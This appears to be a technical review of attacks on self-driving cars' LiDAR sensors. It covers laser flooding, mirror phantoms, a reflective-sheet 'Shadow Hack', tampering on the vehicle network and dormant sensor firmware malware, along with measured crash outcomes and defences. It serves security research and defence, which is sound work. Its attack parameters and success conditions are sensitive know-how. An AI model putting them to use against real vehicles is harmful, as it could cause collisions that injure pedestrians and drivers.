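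Most of the points are still in the scan, but in the wrong places. If the 72 points on a car 40 m ahead were spread evenly over a 100 m range, about 1% would land within half a metre of their true distance, so on average fewer than one would stay on the car. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* calls such a scan nearly random noise and tries to recover the scene from the raw light signal instead.

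When Sato and colleagues aimed a flooding attack at a LiDAR facing five real cars, the version of PointPillars used in Apollo detected none of them for over ten seconds. They then simulated Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, with ten runs for each setting. With the VLP-16 and Helios, there were no collisions if the attack began 10 m from the car, presumably because Apollo had already slowed down, but every run ended in a collision if it began at 18 m or more. Flooding caused about as many collisions as the blind-zone attack, although it removed fewer points. Helios did no better than the VLP-16 despite its random timing. There were no collisions with the fingerprinted XT32. With only ten runs per setting, ten collisions are compatible with a true collision rate as low as 74%.

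### At 60 km/h on a private road

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a car moving at normal road speeds. On a private road, a person drove a car with a Horizon on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. Roadside equipment tracked the sensor automatically and began flooding it from about 110 m away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured the results over the last 70 m before the pedestrian. They used the sensor maker's own detector.

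At 60 km/h, the results were as follows.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Pedestrian's points removed | Detector missed the pedestrian | Missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 97% | 100% | 24% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 20–30 m | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| 10–20 m | 93% | 85% | 0% |
| 0–10 m | 87% | 85% | 50% |

Speed made little difference. Between 30 and 70 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in every scan at all six speeds. Closer than 30 m, the attack was if anything less effective at 10 km/h than at 60 km/h. The last column, which shows the miss rate without an attack, matters for the nearest and farthest distances. Within 10 m, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without an attack, so the attack accounts for only part of the 85%.

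At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 m to brake, not counting reaction time, so a pedestrian who reappears at 20 m reappears too late. The 96% in the band just before that point comes from few scans. The car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so if the sensor made ten scans a second, four runs would give about 24 scans, and 96% would mean that the detector found the pedestrian in only one of them.

Sato and colleagues also injected a false wall at 60 km/h on a VLP-32c with regular timing. The sensor registered about 250 false points when the wall was 50 to 60 m ahead and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 m.

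A human drove in these runs. The researchers also tested a self-driving vehicle, a small research platform running Autoware with a VLP-32c, using an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of the mock car. Under flooding, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. When the attack created a false wall, the vehicle stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers kept the speed to 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the false-wall test, for safety and because the site was limited.

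The fast runs show that flooding can hide a pedestrian from a detector until it is too late to brake, and the slow run shows that a driving system acts on the missing data. Nobody has combined the two in one test. Autoware relied on LiDAR alone to detect obstacles in this test, and the attack assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. The researchers didn't test commercial robotaxis, which have several LiDARs, cameras and radars and may respond differently. They warned companies that use LiDAR in self-driving cars before publishing.

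### Which parts of a car the detector needs

Both removal methods try to erase every point on an object. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) ask whether some parts matter more than others. They divide the view into vertical slices, each 1° wide, that fan out from the sensor. They estimate how much each part of an object contributes to the detector's score and combine the estimates from thousands of scenes into one map for cars and another for pedestrians. For cars 5 to 8 m ahead, most of the contribution came from the edges and corners.

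The attack changes only the slices with the most weight. With 20 slices changed, it hid 96.6% of the cars in nuScenes scans from PointPillars, compared with 78.3% for a simulated flood and 73.5% for simulated blind-zone removal. To match the success of either, it needed half as many slices on nuScenes and three quarters as many on KITTI. Changing three slices hid 97% of pedestrians. Using a map made with PointPillars, the attack also hid 94.8% of cars from another detector, SECOND, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network.

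You and colleagues ran all of this on recorded data, without firing a laser at any sensor. The flood and blind-zone attacks they compared against were also digital imitations. They simulated aiming errors by converting the 10 cm and 35 cm errors that Sato and colleagues had measured on the VLP-16 into sideways errors of up to 4°. But Sato and colleagues describe both errors as running along the line of sight, so they change a point's distance, not its direction. The test shows that the attack tolerates some sideways error, but not that real equipment could hit the chosen slices.

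The result is more useful as a finding about detectors. If a detector relies on only a few slices of a car to detect it, the number of points left on an object is a poor guide to whether it will be detected. You and colleagues suggest training detectors to rely on more of the object, but they haven't tried it.

### Is hiding worse than adding?

You et al. write that hiding real objects is regarded as more dangerous than adding false ones because it is more likely to cause fatal collisions, but they cite no evidence. The 2025 road tests fit the claim, since the vehicle crashed when the mock car disappeared and only stopped for the false wall. A car may hit an undetected person at full speed, whereas a false obstacle causes braking, which is dangerous mainly if someone is following too closely.

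Hiding an object is harder to turn into an accident, however, because there has to be a real obstacle in the car's path and the attack has to keep working. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal leads to a collision only if it is continuous, happens at close range, and affects a car whose fusion relies mainly on LiDAR. Hiding a pedestrian from a car that approaches at 60 km/h, from 70 m away to 20 m, takes three seconds, or about 30 scans. Sato and colleagues point out that a false wall, by contrast, could cause hard braking if it succeeded for only a few scans. A brief lapse in hiding an object does not always prevent a collision, though. In one of the 2024 simulations by Sato and colleagues, Apollo detected the hidden car again for a moment and still hit it.

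The design of the car also affects which attack is easier. A system that requires the LiDAR and the camera to agree, as Autoware's fusion does, is hard to fool with a false car in an empty lane but easy to fool by hiding a real one. A system that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle has the opposite weakness. Detectors show a similar trade-off, depending on their training data. In the nine-sensor study, PointPillars trained on Waymo's or Apollo's data resisted false cars better but missed real ones more easily under attack, and training on nuScenes or data from the ride-hailing company Lyft had the reverse effect.

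On balance, the claim is right about the harm from an attack that succeeds, and the spread of random timing strengthens it, because random timing blocks precise false shapes but not floods. Even so, a car may still be able to defend itself against hiding. A false car made of thousands of well-placed points can look like a real one, whereas a flood fills part of the view with scattered points, a pattern that rarely occurs otherwise. Sato and colleagues argue that software could recognise this pattern fairly easily, and that even slowing down in response might prevent some deaths.

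## Mirrors, dark surfaces and shaped objects

In passive deception, the attacker arranges the scene instead of adding light as a laser spoofer does. Every return is therefore an echo of the sensor's own pulse, so even a sensor that fingerprints its pulses accepts it. The car can still misperceive the scene because the detector misreads correct points, part of the road returns no echo, or a mirror has redirected the light.

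### Shapes made to fool a detector

The oldest of these methods exploit the object detector. From 2019, researchers computed unusual shapes that a detector would misjudge. Cao and colleagues 3D-printed such obstacles, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), and Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) tried theirs on a real LiDAR in a basic indoor test. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) used highly reflective objects to change the brightness and measured distance of the returns, which made a detector miss real objects.

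In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker computes such shapes against a learned model, and that the defences consist of making that model more robust. But an attacker does not always need a special shape. In 2022, Wan and colleagues showed that cardboard boxes beside the road could make cautious planning software stop a car permanently. This could happen even if the sensor measured the boxes correctly and the detector recognised them.

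### A shadow with no car

A car blocks the laser beams, so the road behind it returns no points. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Shadow Hack, which produces such a gap without a car. The researchers laid a flat mirrored sheet on the road, which reflected the beams onwards instead of back to the sensor. The object detector PointPillars then reported a car on the empty sheet.

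They trace the error to the labels in KITTI, the detector's training data. KITTI's labellers could also see the camera images, and they marked cars that the LiDAR had barely registered. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no points at all and about 10% contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to sometimes detect a car on an empty patch of road.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The attack failed on PointPillars models trained on nuScenes or Lyft data, where only objects with LiDAR points have labels. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI by a similar rule, the attack became much less effective. However, PointPillars trained on nuScenes reported every injected car in the nine-sensor study, no matter how smeared the car was, so nuScenes isn't a safer training set in general.

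In simulation, PointPillars reported the false car in practically every scan from 11 to 21 m away, and another detector, SECOND-IoU, did so from 8 to 23 m. PointRCNN never reported it. That detector classifies individual points, and a gap has none. On a real road with a real 64-beam sensor, the range was shorter:

| Distance to the sheet | PointPillars reported a car | SECOND-IoU reported a car |
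|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 scans by a stationary sensor, so it is closer to one measurement repeated 50 times than to 50 independent tests. The detectors ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, and a higher threshold would probably have rejected some of the false cars. For PointPillars, the attack worked somewhere between 5 and 20 m ahead, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second.

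Beam spacing explains much of this. With a sensor 1.73 m above the road and beams about 0.7° apart, neighbouring beams strike the road roughly 0.7 m apart at 10 m but 2.9 m apart at 20 m. A distant sheet therefore intercepts few beams, and far enough away it lies between two of them. Very close to the car, the sensor covers too little of the road for the gap to show. In a simulation with a 128-beam sensor, the attack worked from 4 to 12 m and from 21 to 30 m but failed in between, where the beams landed close together.

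Dark material removed points less reliably than a mirror. An infrared-absorbing cloth removed 99.5% of the road's points on the VLP-16, but less than 10% at most distances on three other sensors. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the VLP-16 has a less sensitive receiver or weaker pulses. The mirrored sheet removed over 96% on average on all five sensors, but water droplets, dirt and dents spoil its reflection, and wind can move it.

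They also propose a simple defence, BBValidator, which counts the points inside each box the detector reports, leaving out a thin layer near the road, and rejects boxes with too few. With suitable settings, it rejected the false car in all 111 attacked scans. It changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary KITTI scans by less than 0.02 percentage points. In a separate test, higher settings sometimes rejected real vehicles, although the camera still detected them.

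### Points behind a mirror

An upright mirror can put points where nothing stands. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, describe the path. The pulse strikes the mirror, bounces onto an object and returns the same way. The sensor halves the total path as usual, so the distance it records is

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

Here $d_{LM}$ is the distance from the sensor to the mirror, and $d_{MS}$ is the distance from the mirror to the object. If the mirror is 5 m away and the object is 4 m from the mirror, the echo arrives after 60 nanoseconds. The sensor records a point 9 m away in the direction of the mirror, or 4 m behind the glass, where a person looking into the mirror would see the object. Points from many beams form a mirror image, or phantom, with the object's true size and shape.

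Yahia and colleagues placed mirror tiles at a corner on their campus and drove a car with a 128-beam LiDAR towards them from about 20 m away at 8 km/h. They tried three mirror areas at three angles, and false points appeared in all nine combinations. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, who later analysed the same recordings, the false points were an image of the approaching car.

Bouferroum and colleagues labelled the phantom's points by hand in 224 scans. Dividing their counts by the number of scans gives these averages:

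| Mirror area | Points per scan at 30° | At 45° | At 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 m² | 105 | 28 | 8 |
| 0.36 m² | 216 | 77 | 31 |
| 0.60 m² | 250 | 104 | 37 |

A larger mirror gives a denser phantom. The phantom was also denser with the mirror at 30° than at 60°, but it appeared later and more briefly. The angle's effect on the phantom's sideways position is less clear. Yahia and colleagues give a formula in which the offset grows with $\tan(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the mirror's angle. That value is infinite at 45°, one of the angles they tested, so the printed formula cannot be the one that fitted their data.

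### How a self-driving car reacted

Yahia and colleagues ran the Autoware driving software on the car. With the smallest mirror, Autoware registered an unknown object. With the two larger ones, its detector, CenterPoint, detected a phantom car with 65% and 74% confidence. When Autoware then drove at 8 km/h towards the largest mirror, the car stopped abruptly at 30°, when the phantom appeared a few metres ahead. At 45° it stopped partway through the turn, and at 60° before the turn began.

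*Research Summary*, the study's project page, reports a 100% success rate. This is the share of mirror configurations, not scans, that caused some failure of perception. Bouferroum and colleagues ran two detectors on the 216 recorded scans that contained a phantom. CenterPoint reported a car in 13 of them and PointPillars in 4. But Autoware also stops for obstacles that it cannot classify, and with the largest mirror, the phantom formed an obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans. The mirror attack is therefore fairly weak against the detectors but stronger against the whole system.

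Both groups used the driving simulator CARLA to study the consequences in traffic. Yahia and colleagues simply added a cluster of points around the position their formulas predicted. In all three mirror settings they list, the car braked from 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second and the car behind hit it. Bouferroum and colleagues instead traced each beam to the mirror and back, and connected the simulator to Autoware. Autoware stopped the car for the phantom in all 20 runs, but always for less than two seconds. In five further runs with a car following, the follower hit it every time. The simulated follower took 1.75 seconds to react, and a more distant or more alert driver might have avoided the crash.

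Higher speed seems to weaken the attack, because the phantom is visible only within a certain range of distances. In some simulated runs at 35 km/h, the phantom appeared in only three scans and Autoware's tracking software barely registered it. Yahia and colleagues ran all their real-world tests at 8 km/h or less, in clear, dry weather.

### Replacing an object with road

Yahia and colleagues also used a mirror to hide a half-metre-tall traffic cone. The mirror stood between a stationary car and the cone, which was 4 m in front of the car. All of the cone's points disappeared at each of the four angles they tried, and Autoware's map marked the spot as free.

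An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the sensor would normally have detected the board as an obstacle. The mirror instead reflected the beams down to the road. An upright mirror changes the horizontal position of a reflected point but not its height, so the road in front of it appears as more road behind it. The scan therefore doesn't have the empty sector that reveals some laser attacks.

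The evidence for hiding objects is much weaker than the evidence for adding them. The car did not move in the cone tests, and Yahia and colleagues did not let Autoware drive towards the hidden cone. Hiding a larger object would also need a larger mirror, and the car could still hit the mirror itself.

Like injected laser points, mirror images can cause errors in a vehicle's positioning software. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested this outdoors with a Hesai AT128, a sensor that uses pulse fingerprints, mounted on an electric wheelchair. A moving mirror caused position errors of 3.5 to 6.0 m in three positioning programs. In simulation, most of the effect disappeared when the mirror was more than 3 m from the route.

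### Can a genuine echo be false?

In the mirror example, the sensor correctly measured an echo arriving from a certain direction after 60 nanoseconds, during which the light travelled 18 m. The computed point is wrong because the software that converts the delay and direction into a position assumes that the light travelled in a straight line.

It seems better to reserve "spoofed" for forged light or data, and to describe a phantom car seen in a mirror as a true measurement wrongly interpreted. A shop window or a wet road can produce the same kind of image with no attacker involved, and the scan would not show the difference. There is still a case for calling the mirror's result spoofed data, since someone arranged the mirror to deceive and the self-driving car brakes for the phantom just as it would for points injected by a laser. Shadow Hack is an even clearer example of misinterpretation,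 since its scan need not contain any false points. The sensor correctly registered no echo, and the detector mistook the gap for a car.

Many defences verify only where the light or the data came from. Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints can exclude light from other sources, and message authentication codes and data watermarks can reveal later changes to the scan. A mirror attack uses the sensor's own light and does not change the scan after it is recorded, so improving these defences would not help.

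### Defences that still apply

A defence can still check whether the scene is physically possible. MirrorGuard, by Bouferroum and colleagues, relies on the fact that a mirror is opaque. If the sensor registers a flat board and also points behind it in the same directions, the returns for those points cannot have come straight from where the points appear to be. MirrorGuard looks for such points over several scans and deletes them before they reach the detector.

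MirrorGuard also uses brightness, because the light loses energy at the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81% of the echo. The recorded phantoms were far darker, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of their surroundings at the same distance, so much of the darkness probably came from the reflected car's paint. An attacker might therefore choose a brighter object to reflect. When Bouferroum and colleagues doubled the brightness of the recorded phantoms, the share of phantom points that MirrorGuard removed fell from 96% to 89%.

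At the original brightness, 98% of the points the method removed belonged to phantoms. In two public recordings of ordinary city traffic, it removed no object points from the car's path. Those recordings contain only 459 scans, or about 46 seconds of driving if the sensor made ten scans a second. Bouferroum and colleagues have not yet tested the method specifically on glass façades and wet roads, which produce similar reflections without an attacker. It covers fixed, flat mirrors that add objects, not mirrors that hide them. Checks designed for laser injection, such as looking for a missing shadow, largely failed on the recorded phantoms.

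Thermal cameras can also help detect these attacks. Yahia and colleagues found no heat where the phantom appeared to be. In the hiding test, their thermal camera showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warmer asphalt. Hot weather, rain or a dirty lens would make this check less reliable, and a real car that had been parked for hours might also give off little heat.

They also suggest comparing LiDAR with an ordinary camera, assuming that only the LiDAR registers the phantom. This assumption is doubtful because mirrors also reflect visible light. A camera mounted near the LiDAR would see much the same car in the mirror, and image-recognition software might report it. A camera should work better against Shadow Hack, since a reflective sheet on the road looks more like a puddle than a car. In a test by Kobayashi and colleagues, the camera software detected no object on the sheet, but the combined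 system still reported a car because it accepted any object that either sensor detected.

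## Tampering inside the sensor and on the vehicle's network

Laser spoofers and mirrors mislead a LiDAR while it is measuring. In data tampering, the attacker changes the point cloud after the measurement, either in the sensor's own software or on the network that carries the data to the car's computer, so the attack can work without altering the light that reaches the sensor.

Tampering therefore avoids the physical limits on spoofing. It needs no aim, laser power or nanosecond timing, and it can change the whole view at once. However, the data format still limits it. A spinning LiDAR sends packets that list distances for a fixed sequence of directions, and a 32-beam Velodyne needs about 175 packets for one turn. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, explain that an attacker who alters these packets can change or delete distances but can barely change the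 angles. A tampered point, like a spoofed one, therefore lies along one of the sensor's beams.

The car's computer can use this structure to check the number of points in each turn against a known maximum and a rough minimum, and to check that packets arrive at the expected rate. These simple checks would catch an attacker who deletes most of a scan or sends extra packets, but not one who moves a few dozen points.

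Electromagnetic interference falls between spoofing and tampering. In *PhantomLiDAR*, it disturbs the sensor's circuits while they are calculating distances. This seems closer to spoofing, because the sensor would sign or mark the disturbed data as its own. *PhantomLiDAR* tested the attack on physical sensors but not on commercial self-driving cars.

### Four attacks on the network

Marazzi and colleagues distinguish four attacks on the link between the sensor and the computer.

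| Attack | What the computer receives | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Whole false scan | A scan that the attacker made up | A plausible scene |
| Replay | Genuine scans from an earlier moment | A recording |
| Object insertion | The current scan plus an extra object | The current scan and the object's points, perhaps from an earlier scan |
| Object removal | The current scan minus an object | The current scan and the object's position |

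An attacker can insert a fake object without computing a special shape for it. Marazzi and colleagues copied the points of a car or other object to a new place in the same scan, and the object detector reported the copy as a real object. They treated each scan as a plain list of points, the format of KITTI's files. A real sensor's packets hold only one or two distances for each direction, so an inserted object has to replace whatever the sensor measured behind it.

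Marazzi and colleagues assume that the attacker is on the car's network and can pass as the LiDAR. The attacker also has to stop the genuine scans. Otherwise the computer would receive 20 scans a second from a sensor that makes ten, and a check on packet timing would reveal this.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can get onto a car's network. In 2010, a group from two American universities showed that someone connected to a car's internal network could override its brakes and engine. Critics replied that a person with that much access could just cut the brake lines. A year later, the group's *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues) showed that an attacker could take control of a mass-produced sedan without touching it, through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, a doctored music file, the hands-free Bluetooth system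 or a call to the car's built-in modem.

In 2015, researchers remotely reached a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions through its entertainment system, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the next generation of standards that connect a car's computers. These flaws could let attackers take over driver-assistance functions. The new standard's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

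However, none of these cases involved LiDAR data, and access to a car does not always give access to its sensors. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes flaws, since patched, that let hackers open doors and start engines, neither of which requires access to a point cloud. *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, the University of Gothenburg's announcement of a recent study, reports that security gaps have moved from cars' own computers to the apps and cloud services that cars use. McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, writes that more than a third of flaws are in such outside services, which still leaves most of them elsewhere.

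Carmakers have also closed some of the old routes. In 2023, an earlier version of the paper by Hallyburton and Zhang's group, *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, noted that modern vehicles block access from the diagnostic port to the powertrain and the automated driving system. It is realistic to assume that an attacker can reach some part of a car's network, but the published break-ins do not test whether an attacker can intercept and rewrite every LiDAR scan in a production car.

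### An attacker who sees only one sensor

Most earlier studies assumed the attacker knew a lot, such as the inner workings of the object detector or the positions of nearby cars. Hallyburton and colleagues studied in 2023 what an attacker could do with much less knowledge. Their attacker has compromised the LiDAR and sees only its raw data. The attacker knows the packet format and the contents of the sensor's datasheet, but knows nothing about the route, the driving software, the other sensors or how high the LiDAR sits on the car.

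They chose LiDAR because fusion software depends on it most. When they added random errors of 100 pixels to the positions of objects in the camera image, a common tracking method did almost as well as before. Errors of only half a metre in the LiDAR's object positions made its tracking much worse.

They designed eight attacks and tested five. Three of those five require no knowledge of the scene. One adds a phantom object that seems to rush towards the car, one replays recent scans in order, and one replays them in reverse. Reverse replay starts from the latest scan, so the picture does not jump. Other vehicles appear to drive back along their own paths, and on a fairly straight road these false positions still line up with the vehicles in the camera image. In the other two attacks, the malware finds a real object in the data, then removes it or shifts it along the line of sight.

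Hallyburton and colleagues first ran two of the attacks in a simulator against Baidu's Apollo 7.0, which used both camera and LiDAR data. The phantom object made the car brake hard. Under reverse replay, the car hit a stationary car that it had stopped for without the attack. Their program intercepted the packets between the simulated sensor and Apollo, so the results apply to an attacker on the network as well as one inside the sensor.

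They then ran all five attacks on 36 recorded scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, with four designs of driving software. The table gives the share of scenes in which each attack made the software detect a danger that did not exist, first for KITTI and then for nuScenes.

| Attack | LiDAR only | LiDAR and camera | LiDAR and camera, with a check for disagreement | LiDAR and camera, tracked separately in 3D |
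|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | 97%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Replay in order | 33%, 31% | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Replay in reverse | 36%, 32% | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Real object shifted | 65%, 67% | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |
| Real object removed | 5%, 5% | 5%, 14% | 5%, 4% | 0%, 3% |

Adding a camera helped against the phantom but hardly against the shifted object, which stays in line with the camera image. The last design did best because it estimates each object's distance from the camera image alone and compares it with the LiDAR's measurement. Hallyburton and colleagues summarise its failure rate as under 5% for all attacks, but their detailed results include 8% and 14% (five of 36 scenes) for the two replays on KITTI.

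The low figures for removal are misleading because the measure counts only false dangers, and hiding an object cannot create one. They also measured how many real objects the software loses track of. On KITTI, removal made the LiDAR miss about 0.55 more objects per scan. Ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion lost track of only 0.06 more, presumably because the camera still detected the object. The two designs meant to be more secure lost track of 0.42 and 0.43 more. When the sensors disagree, both designs treat the object as fake and drop it, as Autoware's fusion does.

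These were recordings, so the car could not react to what it detected, and the group tested no physical sensor because of the cost. They also concede that the two attacks which first look for a real object may need more computing power than a LiDAR has to spare. The attacks that need no knowledge of the scene avoid this problem, and they were the ones that defeated Apollo.

### Malware that waits for a light signal

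In 2026, two members of that group, Hallyburton and Pajic, put malware into a real sensor, Ouster's 128-beam OS1-128 LiDAR. Ouster's engineers helped them add dormant code to a test version of the sensor's firmware, the software built into the device. A light signal reaching the sensor activates the code, which then alters the points after the sensor has computed them and before it sends them out.

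Unlike a spoofer's laser, the light signal carries no false points and only has to wake the code.

The code activated at about 150 feet (46 m) indoors and at 200 and 300 feet (61 and 91 m) outdoors. It also activated when the sensor was on the roof of a car passing the attacker at up to 35 mph (56 km/h). A person drove that car, and the sensor had no connection to its controls. Hallyburton and Pajic write that every trial "ultimately" succeeded, but they describe a selection of trials and give no success rate per attempt, so the tests don't show how reliably the method works at these distances and speeds.

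Once active, the code could add a person-shaped object, delete real points or put the sensor into an error state. To test whether software would mistake the false person for a real one, the researchers trained an object detector on 7,438 indoor scenes and ran it on two attacked recordings. It reported the false person in every scan of the first recording in which the figure was walking, and in 6,148 of 8,006 scans (77%) of the second. The false person's points were 1.3 cm apart at a distance of 2.0 m, and those of real people were 2.3 cm apart at 3.7 m. The spacing per metre of distance was therefore 0.65 cm for the false person and 0.62 cm for real people, so a filter that looks for unnatural spacing would have little difference to detect.

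Hallyburton and Pajic then moved to what they call a tactical autonomous vehicle, a working self-driving vehicle that follows GPS waypoints using LiDAR and cameras. They did not modify its driving software. With the attacker about 100 feet (30 m) away, they demonstrated each of the three effects once:

- The sensor went into its error state and stopped sending data. The vehicle made an emergency stop on a clear path, and its health report looked like that of an ordinary fault.
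- False people appeared across the vehicle's path, complete with the shadows that real people would cast in the point cloud. The vehicle tried to steer around them and finally aborted its mission.
- The points on a traffic barrel ahead disappeared. The vehicle drove into the barrel, although its cameras were working normally.

The first and third outcomes differ because of how the vehicle handles missing data. When the whole point cloud stopped, the vehicle treated this as a failure and halted. When only the barrel was missing, the packets still arrived on time in the right format, and the software treated the space as free.

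A single collision shows that such malware can cause a crash, but not how often it would. Hallyburton and Pajic did not inspect how the software combined its sensors, so their conclusion that fusion offers no protection is based only on how one system behaved. They also tested no specific defence, though the check that Cao and colleagues proposed for laser removal, which looks for directions with no points, might have flagged the missing barrel.

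The study showed no flaw in any product on sale. Its acknowledgments state that the researchers added the malware by hand to a test-bench version of the firmware, and that the work does not indicate a weakness in Ouster's commercial sensors or its normal supply chain. Hallyburton and Pajic did not release the modified firmware. In their evaluation, they conclude that globally sourced sensor parts "are vulnerable to malware insertion". This goes further than their experiment, because they had the maker's help inserting the malware.

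### How likely is such access?

Hallyburton and Pajic argue that attackers could insert malicious code while a LiDAR is being built or maintained. The code could enter at a component supplier, through an update or through the interfaces that technicians use for calibration. Lasers, chips and code come from many suppliers, and the company that assembles the vehicle rarely inspects the sensor's firmware. Automotive security standards rely heavily on suppliers certifying themselves. Dormant code would also pass tests of normal operation.

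Tampering with software suits an ambitious attacker better than using a laser on one car at a time, because a single infected program would reach every sensor that runs it. eeNews Europe's *attack strategy fools lidar sensors on driverless cars* reports that researchers who studied laser attacks on sensor fusion in 2021 saw little risk of anyone setting up lasers to trick individual cars on a highway. They saw far more risk in war, where a single vehicle can be a valuable target. They also warned that falsifying the points virtually could hit many vehicles at once. Duke University's *WARNING*, on the same research, adds that a single attack is unlikely to hit all cars.

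Such an attack may not be easy. The 2023 paper called sensors attractive targets because their firmware and drivers are openly available online, but in 2026 Hallyburton and Pajic described LiDAR firmware as proprietary. An outsider would probably have to break into a supplier or recruit someone there, and Hallyburton and Pajic cite no case of anyone doing so with a LiDAR. Their malware occasionally activated by itself outdoors, which they attribute to sunlight. A real implant with this fault could be discovered during road tests.

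This looks like a threat from a state or a similarly well-funded group, and is more plausible against military vehicles than private cars. It still deserves attention before a case occurs, because a compromised sensor would put a valid authentication code or watermark on false data.

### Proving what code a sensor runs

Hallyburton and Pajic therefore put protection of the sensor itself first. With firmware signing, the maker attaches a cryptographic signature to each approved program. With secure boot, the device checks that signature whenever it starts and refuses to run a program without a valid one. Many self-driving systems protect their main computer this way, but their sensors may lack this protection. Hallyburton and Pajic also recommend vetting suppliers, buying from more than one, and having independent experts audit the firmware.

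Attestation lets the sensor prove to another device that it is running approved code. In a typical scheme, the car's computer sends the sensor a random number. The sensor computes a short digest from its program memory, the random number and a secret key, and sends it back. The computer checks whether the digest matches the one the approved program would produce. Because the number is new each time, malware cannot reuse an old digest, but the scheme fails if the malware can get both the key and a clean copy of the program.

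Unlike any check on the point cloud, attestation can detect dormant code. Such code adds no false data to the scans until it activates, but it already occupies memory and would change the digest.

How much each remedy helps depends on where the malicious code enters:

| Where the code enters | Signing and secure boot | Attestation | Vetting and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a supplier's program, before the maker signs it | No help | No help | May find it |
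| In the program, after signing | Block it, unless the attacker has the signing key | Reveals it | Little help |
| In calibration or configuration data | Help only if the signature covers this data | Helps only if the digest covers this data | May find the gap |

The first row is the hardest case, because malware in a program that the maker approved has a valid signature and the expected digest. Finding it requires examining the code, and Hallyburton and Pajic point out that malicious logic is hard to tell apart from a LiDAR's ordinary signal processing.

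Attestation is not yet standard for sensors, and Hallyburton and Pajic did not build or test it. They warn that it could delay the data or become a new point of failure. A car also needs a rule for what to do when attestation fails. If the rule is to stop, anyone who can disrupt the exchange can stop the car, much as the malware did by putting the LiDAR into its error state.

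## When false points make a car drive wrongly

An attack on a LiDAR can succeed at four levels:

- **Altered points:** the scan contains false points or lacks true ones.
- **Wrong detection:** the object detector reports something that isn't there or misses something that is.
- **Wrong plan:** after fusion and tracking, the software chooses a speed or path it would not otherwise have chosen.
- **Wrong manoeuvre:** the car brakes, swerves or hits something as a result.

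Most of the published success rates are for the first two levels, and a high rate there can shrink to almost nothing by the fourth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker hides a pedestrian from an approaching car. The attack removes the pedestrian's points in 95% of scans, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 90%. The car has two seconds, or 20 scans, before it must brake. If a single detection is enough to make it brake and the misses are independent, the attack has to work 20 times in a row:

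$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

So the car makes a wrong plan in 12% of approaches. If the car also has a camera that finds the pedestrian in nine approaches out of ten, and software that brakes when either sensor detects a person, it makes a wrong plan in only 1.2%. If half of those pedestrians step out of the way, the car hits someone in 0.6% of approaches.

The result depends heavily on how the tracking software works. If it ignores an object until the detector has found it in two successive scans, the 12% becomes 84%, because two chance detections in a row are rare. Real misses are also not independent. In the 2025 road tests, the detector missed the pedestrian in every scan between 70 and 30 m. If the attack works every time, more scans do not reduce the chance of missing the pedestrian.

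### A 71% success rate and no violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether fooling a detector makes a car drive wrongly. They studied camera attacks, in which printed patterns make a detector miss a stop sign. They filmed altered signs from 45 m down to 4 m and fed the detection rates into a simulator, where driving software drove a car towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The best of the five attacks fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, but none made the car cross the stop line in ten runs per setting.

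The pattern raised the miss rate by only about five percentage points, from 66.4% for the plain sign to 71.2%. Both figures are averages over nine distance bands, and they are high partly because the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m.

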